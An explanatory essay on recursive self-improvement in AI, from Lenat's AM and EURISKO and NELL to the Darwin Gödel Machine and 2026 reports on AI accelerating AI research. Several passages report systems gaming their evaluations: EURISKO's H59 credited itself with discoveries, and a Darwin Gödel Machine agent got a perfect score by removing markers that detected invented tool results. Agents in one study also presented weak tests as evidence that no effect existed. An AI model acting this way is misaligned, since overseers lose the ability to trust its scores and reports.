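Proof is a very reliable test, but it takes a lot of computation and works for too few changes. A computer can sometimes prove that one sorting routine needs fewer steps than another, because that depends only on mathematics. To prove that a new rule for reading X-rays would help more patients, it would need axioms about diseases and patients that nobody knows how to write. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about useful changes have no proof.

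The machine also has difficulty verifying its successors. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. So if the new code will itself make changes based on proofs in the same system, the old code has no general way to prove that those changes will be good. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013.

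Nobody has built a Gödel machine that substantially improved itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it but tests changes to itself instead of proving that they help. It can therefore try many more changes, but it may accept a bad one.

### Five requirements

These designs and arguments suggest five things that a program needs:

1. **A changeable description of its own methods.** The program has to be able to alter how it searches, learns or reasons. Samuel's program could alter only its weights.
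2. **A source of useful changes.** Most random edits to working code break it. If one suggestion in a thousand helps and each takes an hour to test, the program finds an improvement about every six weeks.
3. **A reliable and affordable test.** The program has to be able to tell improvements from mistakes without using up all its time or money.
4. **Gains that carry over to the work of improving.** A chess program that improves at chess is no better at programming. The self-compiling compiler gets faster but doesn't get better at making compilers faster.
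5. **Returns that outrun rising difficulty.** Easy improvements run out. For progress to speed up, the program's ability to find improvements has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.

A test can look reliable and still let in mostly bad changes. Suppose one change in a hundred is an improvement, and the test approves every improvement but also 5% of the other changes. Out of 100 changes, it approves the one improvement and about five bad changes, so only about one approved change in six is an improvement. The rarer improvements are, the more accurate the test has to be.

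The intelligence explosion Good described requires all five. A program that meets only the first four can keep improving as long as good changes don't run out, but its progress will get slower and slower.

### When does progress speed up?

Economists use a simple formula to describe how research becomes more difficult as a technology improves:

growth rate = c × R<sup>a</sup> × A<sup>−b</sup>

Here the growth rate is the percentage by which ability rises in a year, A is current ability, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra research helps. If a is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If a is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by only about 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If b is 1, doubling ability halves the growth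 rate for the same research effort.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>a−b</sup>. Growth speeds up if a/b is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. Each doubling of ability takes 2<sup>b−a</sup> times as long as the one before. The table sets b at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

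| Research effort | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| Rises with ability, a = 0.7 | 1.23 times | About 30 years |
| Rises with ability, a = 1 | The same | 10 years |
| Rises with ability, a = 1.4 | 0.76 times | About 3.9 years |

When a is 0.7, there is no explosion, but ten doublings still take about 30 years instead of a thousand. Self-improvement can therefore matter a great deal even if it keeps slowing down. When a is 1.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 4.1 years. No physical process could do that, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

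The formula treats ability as a single number, which is doubtful for systems with very uneven skills. It also keeps a and b constant, though research might become much harder near some limit or much easier after a new discovery. And it leaves out delays, such as the months a company may need to train a new model.

The assumption about computing power is especially important because AI researchers need computers to run experiments. A program that is twice as good at research may not get twice as much done on the same machines. Suppose that effective research effort, R, is proportional to the square root of ability times computing power. If computing power stays fixed, doubling ability raises R by only 41%. An a of 1.4 then works like an a of 0.7, and an explosion turns into a slowdown. The numbers in the table apply only if computing power grows along with ability or research needs little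 of it.

Published estimates of a/b for AI research fall on both sides of 1. The older self-improving programs mostly had trouble meeting the other requirements first.

### AM, the Automated Mathematician

Before starting Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote two programs meant to make discoveries. AM, the Automated Mathematician, was his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford. It began with about a hundred concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections of objects. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it also had 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring those concepts. One was to generalize any concept that had few examples. AM kept a list of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on whichever had the best reasons.

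It reached prime numbers roughly as follows:

1. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal. It loosened this into a test for whether they were the same length.
2. It then replaced every item in a list with the symbol T. Any list of three items became T T T, and Lenat named such lists "numbers".
3. An operation that combined collections led to addition, and addition led to multiplication.
4. A heuristic suggested studying the inverse of interesting operations. The inverse of multiplication gave AM the divisors of a number.
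5. Another heuristic suggested looking at extreme cases. Numbers with only two divisors are the primes.

In an hour, AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems. But after about 200 discoveries, it began to define concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. After interviewing Lenat, the journalist Johnson (1984) reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%.

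Lenat first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which gave poor guidance about numbers. When he added some new ones, the success rate rose slightly. AM couldn't write its own heuristics, so it failed the requirement to have a description of its methods that it could change. It also failed to carry its gains over, since discovering primes gave it new material to explore but didn't make it better at choosing what to explore.

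Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, found that the step that turned lists into numbers worked only once. It could recognise only a few built-in kinds of change to a list, and the row of identical Ts it produced had no structure left for it to use. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts as inputs to the process that produced them. His own program, CYRANO, represented the number five as the class of all lists with five items, so that it could look for further patterns among such classes.

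### EURISKO, where heuristics edited heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts like any other, so a heuristic that could generalise a mathematical idea could also generalise another heuristic, or itself.

For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic was mainly two large blocks of code, an "if" part and a "then" part, some over a page long. Almost any edit broke the heuristic. Lenat solved this by dividing the code among many labelled slots, such as one for a quick check of whether the heuristic might be relevant and one for what it should print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Because each slot held a short piece of code of a predictable kind, edits began to produce working heuristics.

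One example, which Lenat, in *EURISKO*, describes in detail, went like this:

1. A heuristic called H12 had often been successful. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a record like that.
2. H12's quick check required several conditions, joined by AND. EURISKO made a copy in which OR replaced AND, so that any one condition was enough.
3. The copy passed its quick check much more often, but turned out to be useful no more often than the original.
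4. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the "if" part of a heuristic.
5. Because some of these were probably too strict, EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept that one and a variant of another.

EURISKO tried to improve a heuristic, failed, and learned something about how to improve heuristics, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. LessWrong's article on the program calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems, which is fair if the phrase refers to short sequences like this one.

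EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its main program were much less successful. Lenat had stored the code that chose topics and tasks in a form EURISKO could edit, but its changes to that code always produced bugs. It did find that EQ, a fast equality test, could sometimes replace a slower one called EQUAL, and it occasionally improved its own code this way. Most of the other substitutions were useless or harmful.

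### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called *Traveller*. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Players had to make about 50 design choices for each ship, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The battles needed little skill, so the better fleet usually won.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules, such as armour and energy guns, along with a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to find a general rule that explained the result. Its first changes were random, but later ones followed the general rules it had found, for example that more ships and thicker armour were better. The work took about 1,300 hours of computing.

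EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents at the 1981 tournament had about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced the opponent to 15 ships and EURISKO's fleet to 81. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

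Much of EURISKO's success came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that most of these discoveries had nothing to do with real naval design. He thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

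The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, according to Johnson, announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. A week would not have been enough the first year, but EURISKO still had some general heuristics, including one that the best design is usually nearly, but not completely, extreme. It produced a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if it won a third time, and Lenat stopped entering.

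The second win is good evidence that gains can carry over from one search to another, at least between versions of the same game. The game also made testing practical, because the simulator could apply the rules that decided real matches and EURISKO did not need to model anything else. This fits Szabo's view that automated search works well in the few areas where computers can simulate what matters.

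### Lenat's part in the wins

Lenat checked EURISKO's work about every 12 hours of computing time, usually in the morning after a night's run. He removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The program had found all the innovative designs, but he had caught mistakes that EURISKO would have wasted a lot of time on before correcting them.

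Lenat also helped at the tournament. The last opponent in 1981 had a fleet more like EURISKO's. He pointed out to the opponent that if EURISKO started losing, it could send out one small ship that was almost impossible to hit, repair the rest behind it and start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

The 60/40 division was only Lenat's estimate, and he didn't report a run without his help for comparison. But if the estimate is even roughly right, EURISKO was not improving itself independently. Lenat did an important part of the testing by deciding which of its new rules to keep.

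### The rule that credited itself

EURISKO gave each heuristic a "worth" of up to 1,000, which rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. He eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers without having contributed anything.

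H59 could do this without any cleverness because EURISKO produced many variants and kept those with high scores. A rule that raised its own score would survive whether or not it was useful. Lenat found this hard to prevent because heuristics could edit any code, including any safeguards he added. He finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics couldn't change it.

This shows that two of the requirements conflict. A self-improving program needs to be able to change its methods, but if it can also change the test, it may improve its score without improving anything else. Lenat solved the problem by protecting part of EURISKO from changes, but the program could then no longer improve that part, even if that part was limiting its performance.

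Another faulty heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had written. It was one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

### Why progress stalled

EURISKO made some progress in other fields. In computer chip design, it found a simple device that performed two logical operations at once. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Eleven of them were valuable heuristics and seven were useful kinds of slot, but none of the heuristics was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. It never reached the point where each batch of new heuristics made the next much easier to find.

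At first Lenat thought the trouble was that AM needed better heuristics, but by 1983 he put more weight on how the programs represented ideas. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that every item in it was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got the definition of a list of lists, which also makes sense. Small edits often produced meaningful definitions because Lisp and mathematics are closely related.

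Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp, so the same kind of edit usually ruined them. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, edits to them began to fail too. Lenat and Brown developed this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), where they asked "where the meaning really resides" in a program's discoveries. Some of AM's apparent talent for mathematics came from Lisp, and some came from Lenat, who recognised rows of Ts as numbers.

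Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure. Some of the published rules relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar", so readers couldn't tell how much of the performance came from the rules and how much from unexplained code. In a draft reply, Lenat agreed with their general point about how researchers should report their work. He also acknowledged that the 243 published rules corresponded to only about 150 in the program, some of them very large.

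By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation, that discovery programs need a huge stock of common knowledge, which became the argument for Cyc. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, suggested that AM had succeeded because its ways of combining concepts produced many interesting ones, and that neither the heuristics nor the Lisp code mattered much. He cited as evidence a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by trying combinations without heuristics.

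Shen's result casts serious doubt on the idea that AM's heuristics made it a good mathematician. It explains EURISKO's record less well, since Lenat reported that random edits to heuristics nearly always failed until he changed how EURISKO stored them. Researchers can now investigate this more directly. After Lenat died in 2023, White_Flame announced the discovery of both programs in a Stanford archive in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, and another user later ran EURISKO almost unchanged.

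Judging by the published record, EURISKO's main weakness was in generating useful changes. It could make small edits to short pieces of code, but it didn't understand programming well enough to redesign anything large. Lenat also had to enter new concepts by hand for each field. Its gains then didn't keep up with the rising difficulty, because better heuristics for fleets or chips did little to improve its programming. Its test worked well for *Traveller* battles but was much less reliable for judging heuristics, as H59 showed.

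### NELL and the internet cookies

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, tried to improve by reading. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and left it running day and night. They gave it categories such as cities and sports teams, with about a dozen examples of each, and access to a large collection of web pages. It then repeated a simple cycle:

1. Find phrases that often appear around known examples, such as "mayor of" before the name of a city.
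2. Use those phrases to find new candidates.
3. Add the candidates with the strongest support to the list of known examples.
4. Use the longer list to find more phrases.

NELL came closer to recursive improvement than Samuel's program did, because the facts it learned by reading helped it read better. Lenat had hoped Cyc would do something similar. But NELL's mistakes also led to more mistakes. It once classified internet cookies as baked goods, and because people write about deleting both cookies and computer files, it began to classify files as baked goods too.

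Mitchell's group had tried to prevent this by telling NELL that some categories exclude each other, such as city and person. That caught many errors but far from all. NELL added about 242,000 beliefs in its first 66 cycles. The researchers estimated from samples that 90% of the beliefs added in the first 22 cycles were correct, compared with 71% in the next 22 and 57% in the last 22.

NELL therefore didn't meet the requirement for a reliable test. It judged new beliefs largely by how well they fitted its existing ones, some of which were wrong. A *Traveller* battle tested EURISKO's fleet independently of the program's own assessment, but nothing in NELL's cycle independently checked its beliefs about cookies. After about six months, the researchers began to correct its worst mistakes by hand. NELL also couldn't redesign its learning methods, so even a perfect test would have improved its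 reading but not its ability to design better methods.

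## How much AI now contributes to building better AI

Language models are far better programmers than EURISKO was, and researchers now let them rewrite the software built around them. Staff at AI companies give them a growing share of the work on the next model. Estimates of how much this speeds up AI progress range from no significant effect at Google DeepMind to a large speedup, though less than a doubling, at Anthropic.

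### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let an AI agent rewrite the software that gives its language model tools and instructions. Their first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The system then repeated this loop 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many children already lowers it.
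2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at a programming test and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tries the child on ten programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising children face 200 tasks.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

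The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python programs, and its best descendant solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the new features were ones a human programmer might have added, such as viewing a few lines of a file at a time, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

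A comparison run suggests that the improvement was recursive, meaning that the improved agents were better at improving agents as well as at the test. When the original agent made all the changes, the scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The archive also mattered, because the score twice fell below the parent's on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, and a search that kept only the current leader would have abandoned that line.

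The features also helped models that the search had not used. With the final agent's software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks instead of 19%, and OpenAI's o3-mini solved 33% instead of 23%.

But the language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining it for future work because of the computing required. They also kept the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parent agents constant. The system could find better ways to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it could not give the model new knowledge or make it reason better. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

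The system also exploited its scoring method, a problem Lenat had seen in his own work. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the research, reported a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results.

### Later self-modifying agents

Several groups have since changed the parts that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. If agent A solves 45% of the tasks but its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 48%, the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. Another program, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while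 working on a task.

Hyperagents (2026) also lets the agent edit the procedure that produces its modifications, which removes one of the original system's fixed limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this produced gains in more than one field. The agent can improve how it changes its tools and instructions, but it still does not train the model it runs on. Training work takes place mainly inside AI companies, where agents assist human researchers.

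### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI published two reports on this in autumn 2026. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to review tasks that OpenAI's research staff had given to coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

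| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives figures for broader categories, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

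OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could shift the averages considerably. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might instead hand over harder work as they came to trust the agents, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

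The amount of agent work rose even faster than the success rates. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more research progress, though, because agents can spend a whole day on ideas that don't work.

A survey of 101 research staff came closer to measuring the value of AI agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. A team of ten that would rather lose four people than its agents must think that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without them. That would make each person at least 67% more productive. However, the question was hypothetical.

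Most of the ideas still came from people. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

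### Agents attempt two unpublished papers

OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks and usually know what a good result would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could manage without that help. They gave agents the central questions of two then-unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The answers weren't online or in the model's training data, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

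One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles what it was meant for. Each agent ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, extra money for computing, and access to the open web.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had wrongly predicted that errors would trap the agents in a loop.

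The agents mainly failed at judging their own research. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with ambitious ideas similar to the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up when the results were poor. They then presented these weak tests as evidence that no effect existed. Each spent less than half of its model budget.

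The agents also had AI reviewers. One of these, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They identified the papers as inadequate but couldn't find a better approach. The reviewer's rejections don't prove that it was a reliable judge, since it never saw a good paper and might have rejected everything.

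Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw was probably not their main cause. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the experiment is good evidence about mid-2026 models but weaker evidence about December's.

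The results fit OpenAI's fairly well. Agents can do many of the pieces of a research project once someone has divided it up, but in the shadow evaluation they were poor at deciding which pieces were worth doing. AI companies may not need them to do that yet, because much of the work of improving a model is raising a known score, which agents are good at. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development is like this.

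### Has AI progress become faster?

Task success is only indirect evidence of the pace of progress. A more direct method is to measure how quickly each company's models improve and whether that rate has changed.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. An index that combines many benchmark scores into one number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

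METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2.

Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. But even if they were right about the tasks people had in mind, research as a whole would speed up much less. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explain this with Amdahl's law, under which the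 parts of a job that don't get faster limit the whole. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to:

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

The whole job then goes only about twice as fast.

Counts of code raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies that a researcher's output more than doubled. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

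There are other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam points out that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is usually easier than leading. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR notes that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

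The other two leading companies report much smaller changes:

| Company | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its index since October 2025, compared with its own earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast |
| OpenAI | Its index since August 2025, compared with an outside estimate of the industry's rate | 16.4 points a year against 14 |
| Google DeepMind | Its index over time | Steady growth |

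The OpenAI figures come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The outside estimate, by the research group Epoch AI, starts in late 2024. It doesn't show how fast OpenAI was moving before it had good agents, so it can't establish that AI caused the 17% difference.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* instead measures loss, which is a model's prediction error on text it has not seen. Loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

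Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

In an interview that The News International covered in late November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant AI that helps build its successors. The situation may have changed in the few weeks since the October finding, or AI may have helped with many of the improvements without making them arrive faster than the old trend. Until DeepMind publishes newer measurements, the October finding should count for more than his statement because it rests on a record of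 scores.

### What the laboratories do not disclose

These comparisons would be easier if companies published the same information. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October review for RAND, found that no company had disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on three basic questions:

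- how much of the research AI has automated
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs
- how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas

OpenAI's November interviews begin to answer the last question, but they cover only what researchers remember about two models. OpenAI's disclosures have also been uneven. In July it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this.

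Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but withholding the details means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

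### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself".

The loop works roughly like a chain reaction. Its strength is 1 if each improvement leads to another of the same size. Naam's estimate would put today's loop between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an improvement of 10 points leads to another of 2 points, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5, so AI adds a quarter to the original gain. Further progress then has to come from people, money and computers. At 1 or above, the improvements would continue without that help.

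By contrast, the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. All the authors held this view, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

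They differ on inputs such as how well agents do research today. From records of work inside companies, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, because an expert in a company may need as little as a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer would. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long.

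The 16-minute figure also depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of all tasks of two to four hours, so at a 50% success rate the figure would be around two hours. The stricter standard makes sense for an AI that works alone, because it has to complete many tasks in a row. An agent that succeeds at each task 46% of the time, with no second attempts, would get through ten in a row about once in 2,400 tries. But a researcher supervising an agent can throw away its failures, so agents can be very useful long before they are reliable.

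Suppose that replacing a researcher requires 80% success on tasks that take a 40-hour week. In October 2026, AI could do 16-minute tasks at that success rate. To reach 40 hours by the end of 2027, the task length would have to double a little over seven times, or about once every two months. Naam finds that between June and October it grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. If his measure is the right one, the AI Futures Project's date looks too early.

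The project gives more weight to another input, how much AI already speeds up research. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is doing so at one laboratory. Naam thinks published data leave AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration uncertain, and he objects that the company removed the best evidence from METR's report. If METR's estimate is right, a 16-minute horizon can be compatible with a doubling of the pace, because METR found that most of the benefit came from assistance rather than from agents working alone.

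They also need to estimate the ratio a/b in the earlier growth formula, which has to exceed 1 for AI research to keep speeding itself up. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio for AI software at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their range includes both a process that fades quickly and an explosion. Naam expects diminishing returns to continue unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, or of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

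A doubling of the pace doesn't show whether it will later level off or keep rising with each better model, because when AI first takes over part of the research, progress speeds up whether a/b is 0.7 or 1.4. Anthropic has about one year of faster progress, which is too little to tell which will happen, and the AI Futures Project's dates require more confidence in further acceleration than the published evidence supports. Naam's estimate is also uncertain, because agents' success on OpenAI's longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives another reason for caution, reporting that OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year before a somewhat better one suddenly began to solve many of them. The company thinks pretraining research could see a similar change as early as 2027.

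### Did this start from the older techniques?

The agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use to improve AI are general language models that could already write programs, read papers and follow instructions before anyone used them for this work. People built those models through decades of ordinary research, and no expert system or genetic algorithm improved itself to that level.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, selection and testing resemble older evolutionary search, and EURISKO had already edited its own rules, though only in small pieces. The general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added the ability to read a record of failures, think of a missing feature and write it into a working program. The finished software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 40 percentage points but o3-mini's by only ten, so the value of the improvements depended heavily on the model using them.

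The older techniques still help AI improve AI. That machine uses evolutionary search, and its language model was trained with gradient descent. But AI began to improve AI only after people had used some of these techniques to build a general model.

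## Does research on cognition have to come first?

AI companies built general language models without a theory of how people think. Many researchers had expected that to be impossible, and some still expect it to stop short of AGI. Three different claims tend to get mixed together in this dispute:

| Thesis | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Nobody can build AGI without first understanding cognition | Someone builds it without that understanding |
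| Speed | Studying cognition is the quickest route to AGI | Other methods get there sooner |
| Trust | People can't predict or rely on an AI unless they understand how it thinks | People manage to do so by other means |

A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another. For instance, someone who thinks engineers could produce AGI by trial and error may be more worried about trusting it for that reason.

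"Cognition" is also ambiguous. It can mean the workings of the brain, the way people think and learn, or intelligence in general, including kinds that no animal has. Mapping circuits in the cortex may be no help in finding out what every learner needs, whether it runs on neurons or chips.

### The argument for necessity

The strongest of the three claims rests on three premises:

1. General intelligence depends on certain mechanisms, such as those that let people grasp causes or invent explanations.
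2. Existing AI methods lack these mechanisms.
3. People will discover them only by studying minds.
4. So people have to understand cognition before they can build AGI.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Even if something is missing, engineers might find it by experiment, or training might produce it inside a network without anyone noticing.

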